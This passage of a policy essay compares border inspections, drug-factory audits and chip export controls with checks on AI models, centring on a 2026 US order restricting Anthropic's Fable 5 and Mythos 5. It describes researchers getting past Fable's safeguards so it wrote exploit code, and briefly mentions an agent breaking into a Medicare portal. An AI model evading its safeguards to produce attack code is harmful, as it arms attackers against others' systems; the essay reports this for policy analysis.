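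The World Trade Organization (WTO) later restricted these inspections. Exporters had complained about delays, having to hand over confidential business information, and inspectors who replaced the contract price with their own estimate. Replacing the price was hard to reconcile with the WTO's customs valuation rules, which normally start from the price the buyer actually paid. An agreement that took effect in 1995 set time limits and let exporters appeal. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, forbids members to require pre-shipment inspection for customs valuation or tariff classification.

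Another objection was that governments could hire foreign firms instead of repairing their own customs services. *Integrity in Customs*, a chapter in a handbook for customs officials, describes pre-shipment inspection as sometimes being a quick fix that works around corruption. A country that hired foreign firms to evaluate every AI model might likewise never train people who could judge the quality of the evaluations. The 2017 ban does not cover inspections for other purposes, such as safety, although the agreement discourages members from introducing new ones.

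### American officers in foreign ports

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. Finding it in an American port might be too late. In January 2002, US Customs started the Container Security Initiative, which stations its officers in foreign ports.

GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how the scheme works:

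1. Carriers and importers send cargo information to the United States at least 24 hours before loading.
2. US officers use software to pick out high-risk containers and try to resolve any discrepancies in the paperwork.
3. If doubts remain, they ask the host's customs officers to scan the container for radiation or take an image of its contents.
4. If the scan looks suspicious, they ask the host to open the container.
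5. If the host declines, they can order the carrier not to load it, or have it examined when it reaches the United States.

The American officers don't need authority to open containers in a foreign port, because they can ask for a container to be opened and can keep it off a ship bound for the United States. By September 2024, 61 ports were taking part. In 2022, the participating ports handled 72% of cargo shipped to the United States by volume.

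In 2005, 35% of US-bound shipments from participating ports did not get the initial risk check, according to a GAO audit reported by FleetOwner (2005). Some ports had too few American officers, partly for diplomatic reasons and partly for lack of workspace. In 2013, GAO found that the programme did not operate in about half of the ports that US Customs considered high-risk, while about a fifth of the ports it did cover were lower-risk. Customs had chosen the first 23 ports mainly by their volume of trade and had not assessed foreign ports for the programme since 2005.

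The host country can also make the arrangement harder to run. US officers left Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2021, and visa restrictions kept their replacements out, according to HSToday. The Americans continued to check cargo information remotely from the United States, which they could do because shippers had to send it to them directly, whether or not an officer was in the port.

Nobody has shown how well the programme prevents an attack. In 2005, GAO reported that US Customs had trouble measuring the effectiveness of its targeting and inspections. In 2025, it found that the Department of Homeland Security still had not fully assessed its wider approach to securing ships and cargo. *Maritime Security* (Grover, 2016) reported no known case of anyone using a container to transport a weapon of mass destruction, but it is hard to tell whether the inspections deterred terrorists or none had tried.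 Officials could learn more by hiding harmless test objects in containers and counting how many the inspectors find. An AI regulator could test its evaluators in the same way by giving them a model with a known hidden fault.

### The mandate to scan every container

Congress wanted to examine every container, not just the suspicious ones. Under the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, no container loaded in a foreign port after 1 July 2012 may enter the United States unless someone there has scanned it for radiation and taken an image of its contents. The government can postpone the rule for two years at a time if at least two of six conditions apply, such as that the scanners cause too many false alarms or would significantly slow trade.

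Foreign governments told the United States that scanning everything contradicted the principle of concentrating on the greatest risks, and some also regarded the rule as a barrier to trade. GAO warned in 2008 that foreign governments might demand the same scans of American exports.

Cost was another obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated the cost at $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years, or roughly $100 to $270 per container at about 12 million containers a year. Imaging more containers at American ports would have cost much less. In a leaked letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, the Secretary of Homeland Security called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive".

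By 2016, the government had postponed the rule three times and, as Grover told Congress, had found no workable way to meet it. The rule was still in the code in June 2025. American policy is now to scan every arriving container for radiation in the United States and to look inside those that seem suspicious. Between 2009 and 2013, the software rated less than 1% of shipments high-risk on average. Customs examined the vast majority of these, but its records were too inaccurate to show exactly what happened to all of them.

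### Preclearance and drug factories

At some airports in Canada, Ireland and a few other countries, passengers flying to the United States go through American border control before they board. Once they land, they can leave the airport as if they had taken a domestic flight. This saves them time and lets airlines fly to American airports that have no border post. There is little public evidence on whether it stops dangerous travellers more often than inspection on arrival does.

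Preclearance gives foreign officers more power than the container scheme does, so the host country has more reason to limit that power. In Canada, American officers can question and search travellers and refuse them entry to the United States, but they can't arrest them and must hand suspects over to Canadian officers. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms applies throughout. The agreement also lets Canada set up similar posts in the United States. An American developer might find Australian evaluators easier to accept under similar limits, if they could inspect and report but not seize anything or stop the company's work in California.

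Drug-factory inspections are a closer match for AI, because the FDA examines how a company makes its product. It can turn away a drug at the border if the factory appears to break American manufacturing rules. Since 2012, the law has also treated a drug as adulterated if its factory delays or refuses an inspection, even if the FDA hasn't proved that anything is wrong with the drug itself.

The FDA has often given foreign factories time to prepare for inspections. Congressional auditors reported in 2019 that it announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, while its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced. It also often relied on translators that the factory supplied. In May 2025, the agency promised more unannounced foreign inspections and said it had found serious problems abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though the foreign factories had been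 warned.

That comparison doesn't show how much a warning matters, because foreign factories may have had more problems. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* provides better evidence from an experiment with vendors who illegally sold Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish. Inspectors visited some vendors on a predictable schedule and others at random times, while undercover shoppers checked whether the fish was still on sale. Random visits reduced sales much more. But visiting more often backfired, because the vendors learned faster how to cheat.

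The FDA is less able to refuse entry to a drug that patients need. To avoid a shortage, it has sometimes allowed imports from a factory it had otherwise barred. An Australian regulator could have similar difficulty blocking an AI triage assistant that a hospital had come to depend on.

### How a model differs from a container

Models are easier to inspect than containers in one respect, because a finding about a set of weights applies to every copy. Only a few dozen companies train advanced models. Thirty audits a year at about $1 million each, Brundage and colleagues' rough price for their second level, would cost a regulator about $30 million, while scanning every container abroad would have cost at least $1.2 billion a year. The failure of the scanning mandate is therefore a poor argument against examining every frontier model. A good argument against it is that there are too few qualified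 auditors.

The comparison is less favourable for the products that companies build on these models. A single country may have thousands of them, so an inspector would have to choose which to check by risk, as US Customs does with containers. A hospital's triage assistant should come near the top of the list, and a tool that drafts its newsletter near the bottom. Refusing entry is also less effective for open-weight models, because a ban, unlike the seizure of a container, leaves existing copies in place.

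The contents of a container should stay the same after inspection as long as its seal is intact, but a model can change after inspection, and the Melbourne assistant could do so overnight. The FDA deals with a similar problem by checking whether a factory can keep making good batches. An AI inspector could likewise examine how the developer tests each new version and require the developer to announce changes.

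A hosted model also never passes through a border post, but Australia could still forbid the hospital to buy the assistant or order the host to stop serving Australian customers. The second measure would resemble an order not to load a container. Both measures would work fairly well on hospitals and large cloud companies, which have licences and local offices to lose, but much less well on a person with a foreign account.

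The Philippine lesson applies strongly to a law that checks hosted models but exempts open-weight ones, because some of the people it was meant to stop will switch. Running and adapting an open-weight model has a fixed cost, so a bored teenager might give up while a well-funded criminal group pays. The law would then reduce the number of offenders but not necessarily the amount of serious harm. The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. A threshold based on computing power could have a similar effect if developers learned to build dangerous models just below it.

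A model can also do harm before anyone ships it. The container programme moved inspections from the port of arrival to the port of departure because inspecting on arrival might be too late. The equivalent check on a model, made when it ships, would still have been too late to stop the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. None of the four arrangements was designed to prevent harm during development, though drug inspections come closest because the inspector sees the factory in operation.

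Australia could borrow the FDA's rule on refused inspections. If a developer refused to let an approved inspector examine its models and safety controls, Australian hospitals couldn't buy its products. The regulator would not have to prove that an unexamined model was dangerous. The threat would be weaker than the FDA's because Australia is a much smaller market than the United States.

Australia could also hire inspectors, as Indonesia did with SGS. Choosing and paying them itself would avoid the main problem in Gujarat, where the factories paid their own auditors. Australian officials would still have to read the reports, make the final decisions and act on them. But a developer would have to show an AI evaluator its weights, logs and internal records, which are far more valuable to a thief or a competitor than the contents of the crates that exporters opened for SGS.

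Surprise visits would be harder to arrange at an AI company than at a fish market, because an evaluator needs an account and security clearance first. An evaluator already inside the company could still choose training runs at random and ask for their logs that afternoon. The experiment with fish vendors suggests that the choice should stay unpredictable, and that inspecting more often might teach the company what the evaluator tends to miss.

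Inspecting a model abroad depends on the host country's consent. The American government could refuse visas to Australian inspectors, or forbid a developer to show them a model the government considered sensitive. Australia could then keep the product out or examine it on arrival, as US Customs can when a foreign port won't open a container. For a hosted model, examining it on arrival would mean testing it through the hospital's own login.

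## What export controls on chips and models show

Export controls let the country that produces a good decide who abroad may have it, while border inspections mostly protect the country that receives it. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also controlled access to two of Anthropic's models.

### The exporting country's tools

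The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main tools are:

- A licence is official permission for a particular export. The exporter names the item, the buyer and the intended use, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application alongside BIS.
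- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so a company may need a licence to show a design to its own engineer. American permanent residents don't count as foreign.
- An end-use check is a visit or inquiry by American officials to confirm that goods are where, and used as, the licence says.
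- A validated end user is a foreign company or site that BIS has approved in advance. Suppliers can send it listed items without applying for a licence each time. BIS extended this scheme to foreign data centres in 2024.
- An "is informed" letter tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments first.

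Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed one that covered its A100 and H100 chips. About six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS published general rules that every chip maker could read.

### Chips that have already left

The October 2022 rules required a licence to export chips above certain performance levels to China. Nvidia soon sold versions for China that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened the rules a year later.

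Once a chip is abroad, American officers can look for it only if the government there lets them in. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and can delay them. To put pressure on governments that delay checks, BIS announced on the same day as the chip rules that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS could put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with that company harder. After another 60 days, it could move the buyer to the Entity List, and suppliers would then need a licence they would probably not get. By December, China had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not cooperated.

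This threat works on a government that wants its companies to keep buying American goods, but it does less to deter smugglers, who can buy through a company in a third country and move the chips on after an inspector leaves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers diverted to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that the group had set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More inspectors would still need permission to enter, and would have to be able to tell dummy servers from real ones.

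Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from press reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered China in three months. Its reporters had examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoken to people involved in the deals.

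The newspaper's figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find. At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and the smuggler's markup, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same rate. That falls within Grunewald and Fist's range, though the two figures cover different periods.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

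The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another machine can't answer in its place. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem nearer without extracting the key. A slow reply could mean either that the chip was smuggled or that the network is bad.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for controlled chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that could do this, but it let customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably wouldn't. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in chips it sold there, so American companies might lose legitimate customers if the feature were compulsory.

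Some proposals rely on the host government instead. In March 2025 Anthropic wanted countries to sign agreements with the United States against chip smuggling before they could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Countries with a high risk of smuggling would also have had to align their export controls with American ones.

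Keeping a chip in an approved location does not control who uses it. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without moving them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of use. In June the Commerce Department restricted remote access to Anthropic's models, although the bill had not become law.

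### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable sent questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. These safeguards were the main thing keeping Mythos's hacking abilities from the public.

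Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

Accounts differ on what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions no such request and says officials had given the company only verbal evidence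 of a narrow bypass.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The company now needed an "individually-validated license" before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

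He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with the order, which also covered foreigners with no link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide restriction on every foreign person.

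Anthropic switched off both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everybody. An IP address can suggest which country a user is in, but it doesn't show citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and working at Anthropic. Many requests also came through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might send requests to the models on behalf of foreign staff.

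Anthropic's other models stayed available. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some organisations also kept Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had given to its security partners. The order therefore stopped the public from using Fable, which had safeguards, while some partners could still use an older model known for finding software flaws.

### The government's reasons

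Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" usable, and called the order a last resort against a company that put its product before safety. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also worried that some partners that already had Mythos were too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. That might explain why the government didn't limit the order to users in China and Russia, but it hardly explains a ban on everyone else.

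On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models (including open-weight ones) could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

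Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licences. This explains how BIS usually handles such letters, but not whether the 2018 act required more for this letter, which relied partly on its section on emerging technologies.

Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He identified CAISI, the American testing office, as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated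 as inadequate. Both judgments could be right, because strong safeguards may still not be strong enough for a very dangerous model, but Commerce hasn't published an evaluation showing this.

Kessler also said companies now know that if they don't follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409, BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." A developer deciding whether to hand over its next model for testing would reasonably take into account what happened to Anthropic.

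### What came back, and when

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't mention Fable, the safer version, so for a few days nobody could use Fable even though some customers had access to the more dangerous Mythos 5.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises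 or circumstances changed.

Sources disagree about how fully access to Mythos was restored. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the restrictions on both models as removed, while S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the reversal was partial. Anthropic announced in a post on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", but further down, the post says that only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 and that talks about other partners, including foreign ones, were continuing.

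Distinguishing the licence requirement from access resolves most of the disagreement. The requirement ended on 30 June for both models and all countries, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos had never been on general sale, and Anthropic continued to choose its users in consultation with the government, so the end of the requirement didn't guarantee access for the foreign organisations that had lost the model in June. In August Anthropic was still widening access to Mythos together with its "partners in the U.S. Government", and it didn't say whether those organisations had regained it.

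### Whether an answer is an export

When a nurse in Melbourne sends a question to a model in California and gets an answer, the model stays in California. Whether the American company has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
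|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly foreign employees who can handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who get past the filters | Arguably, if an answer counts as information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

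Lutnick's order extended to the last row. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. BIS still had them on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act suggests that many in Congress thought BIS needed new powers to control remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

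The government's best argument involves distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, selling them begins to look like exporting the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer from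 a model an export.

The risk of distillation also does little to justify such a broad order. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so limiting suspicious bulk use would address it more directly than banning users such as a nurse who asks ten questions a day.

The argument about dangerous answers is stronger in principle, because the user does receive them. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter didn't identify which controlled items the answers would help someone develop, and that answers a model has not yet given are at most potential access.

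Controlling the weights would have been the legally safest option, but it would have done little about the bypass, because ordinary users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might even have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

No court has decided whether Commerce's letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as one of its lawyers discusses in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to decide whether to obey before anyone knew if the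 letter was lawful.

### What the order achieved

The June order worked much faster than chip controls do. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, and no foreign government had to let an inspector in. A chip maker, by contrast, usually can't switch off a chip it has sold.

It is much less clear how much danger this prevented. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, an outside researcher who reviewed the findings reached a similar view and said the testers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computers normally ask.

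The government might answer that the first bypass is a warning. Officials couldn't know in three days whether a small flaw in Fable's filters would lead to a larger one, and a short pause to check would have been defensible. But a nationality rule was an odd way to get that pause, because the rule itself would have left an American criminal free to use the same bypass. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users.

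*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that a rule requiring perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful models at all. Anthropic has proposed a scale for deciding which safeguard bypasses deserve an emergency response. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover.

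By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic says it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would have given both sides more precise terms for their dispute than "narrow" and "cyber weapon", though it wouldn't have settled it.

### What it cost

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the bypass. Baran reports that during the ban, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was holding up legitimate defensive work. Foreign governments and companies learned that an American official could cut off their access overnight. After Fable returned, the new filter interrupted harmless coding work more often.

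The order could also exclude people who test models for safety. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but its British staff were still foreign nationals. Chatham House objects that keeping foreign safety institutes away from such models weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. An exporting country that wants both secure models and outside scrutiny would have to exempt these testers from the start.

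Suppose the Melbourne triage assistant had run on Fable. The letter arrived at 7:21 on Saturday morning, Melbourne time, and the assistant could have stopped that day, although nobody in Australia had done anything wrong. The software firm could have switched to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. But the hospital had not tested the assistant with that model, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their validation requirements before rerouting work. The hospital would have had to choose between an untested assistant and none, and relying on the nurses' judgement would have been safer.

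The firm would have avoided the interruption by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and a letter to Anthropic did not affect them. The earlier American rule on exporting weights, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, also did not cover open-weight models.

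CEPA, a think tank, claims that Chinese competitors gained ground because of the order. That is plausible, but an 18-day interruption is too short to show many customers changing supplier, and low prices already attract people to open models. The effect would more likely appear in products that companies are now designing. A firm that expects to maintain a triage tool for ten years has to consider whether its model will still be available, and the June order gave it a reason to prefer weights it can keep.

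If the firm switched to an open-weight model, the hospital would gain continuity but lose the developer's monitoring and corrections. The firm could instead use a hosted model and keep an open-weight one ready as a backup. The hospital would then need to test the assistant with both models before it needed the backup.

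## Whose approval should count

When the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the restrictions took effect in every country that used them. Sovereignty is the third point of dispute about where checks belong. A country may want to decide which AI systems run in its own hospitals and ministries, and it may also want to be sure that another government can't switch those systems off. Testing models at home helps with the first aim but does almost nothing for the second.

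### What governments want

Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* points out that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide. The June order worked against that aim. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said the order showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind their own export programme. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments began to doubt that they could depend on the United States.

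President Trump has also rejected worldwide regulation of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that he was responding to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had told business leaders in September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November, Burnham said he still hoped for a global agreement and would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 next year, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026).

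The European Commission and Australia have set out their positions mainly through law, but neither the AI Act nor Australia's planned rules require an American company to keep supplying them. France has some protection because Mistral, a French company, trains general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues estimate that these models still fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. A French hospital that lost access to an American model could turn to a French one, though perhaps a weaker one.

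### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AISI is probably the strongest testing office outside the United States, but it still depends on American consent. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

That goodwill stopped being enough in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and gave this reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The official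 described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would fit that policy if the American government had tested it first.

Giving the American government a head start is reasonable on security grounds, because a model that finds unknown flaws could find them in its networks. But a longer head start leaves the British less time to test the model and repair their own systems. A foreign testing office might count as one of the trusted partners that have to wait up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. If AISI had to wait the full 30 days and the developer planned to release the model on day 31, AISI would have one day to do this work.

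The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the agreement. Asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

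Narayan's announcement did not resolve Conner's question of whether the unpublished American framework limits sharing with foreign governments. Publishing the framework would be of limited help, because the September request shows that an official can hold a model back just by asking. A written agreement between the two governments would give AISI more protection, particularly if it set a maximum head start and required the Americans to explain any longer delay.

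### Who controls a shared test

Countries already do some testing together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up offices like AISI, often with British help. Ten institutes, including the EU's AI Office, have worked in an international network that published three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controlled these exercises and twelve African evaluation projects. It distinguishes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test requires. Someone who contributes questions to a test may have some design authority but no infrastructure authority.

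The African projects were chosen from more than 200 sources published between November 2022 and December 2025. Only two project teams had both kinds of control, and only they reached what the study calls high independence. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A grant paid for the roughly 20 hours it used on high-end chips. The other was a group of South African universities that collected and labelled tweets in five languages.

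Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others to run them were only partly independent. Masakhane, an African research community, wrote a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the benchmark's co-authors. If OpenAI had withdrawn the credits, Masakhane could have published its existing results but might have struggled to test the next model.

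In a study of ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. They trained their model on one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware didn't keep the African hospitals out of the analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding also favours grants over company credits. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but Sunbird's grant will run out too. The stronger finding is that control over design alone never brought more than partial independence.

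For the joint exercises, the study recorded what each institute did:

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded place | Led at least part | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK, each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US and Japan, each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
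| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and scored the results by its own rules. The published reports mention no right for Kenya to run the tasks again on a newer model. It is unclear from the reports whether Kenya wanted to run the models and couldn't. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded runs either, and the reports may have left out work that an institute did.

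Scoring was a weakness in both later exercises. In the third, the software that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the grading, and disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network that could object. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to spot these errors had the least control over the scoring. But in the second exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had helped lead the exercise and run its own tests. Control over the models evidently doesn't guarantee good scoring. A Kenyan official deciding whether to trust a result would still want to know that Kiswahili speakers had checked it.

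The exercises were also an easy test of cooperation. The second used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, open-weight models that any institute could have downloaded without permission. Sharing a restricted model like Mythos would require far more trust, and the September request shows that such trust can fail quickly even between close allies.

### Twenty reviews of one model

If twenty countries each required a 30-day review before allowing a new model, and they went one after another, the reviews would take 600 days. If the first country had started reviewing GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026, the last would finish in late April 2028. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, around the time the third country would have been starting. An earlier draft of the June order asked for 90 days for the American review rather than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's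 *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Twenty consecutive reviews of that length would take almost five years.

If all twenty countries work at once, they finish in 30 days. But twenty teams then need sensitive access, such as versions with the safeguards off. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous during a review, and a 30% chance of finding a particular hidden fault. If the teams' chances are independent, the totals are:

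| Teams with sensitive access | Chance that at least one leaks | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 99.9% |

The 1% and 30% figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first few extra teams add a lot of detection for a small extra risk, while later ones add less detection and the risk keeps growing. If all the teams use the same tests, the case for twenty is weaker because they will tend to miss the same faults.

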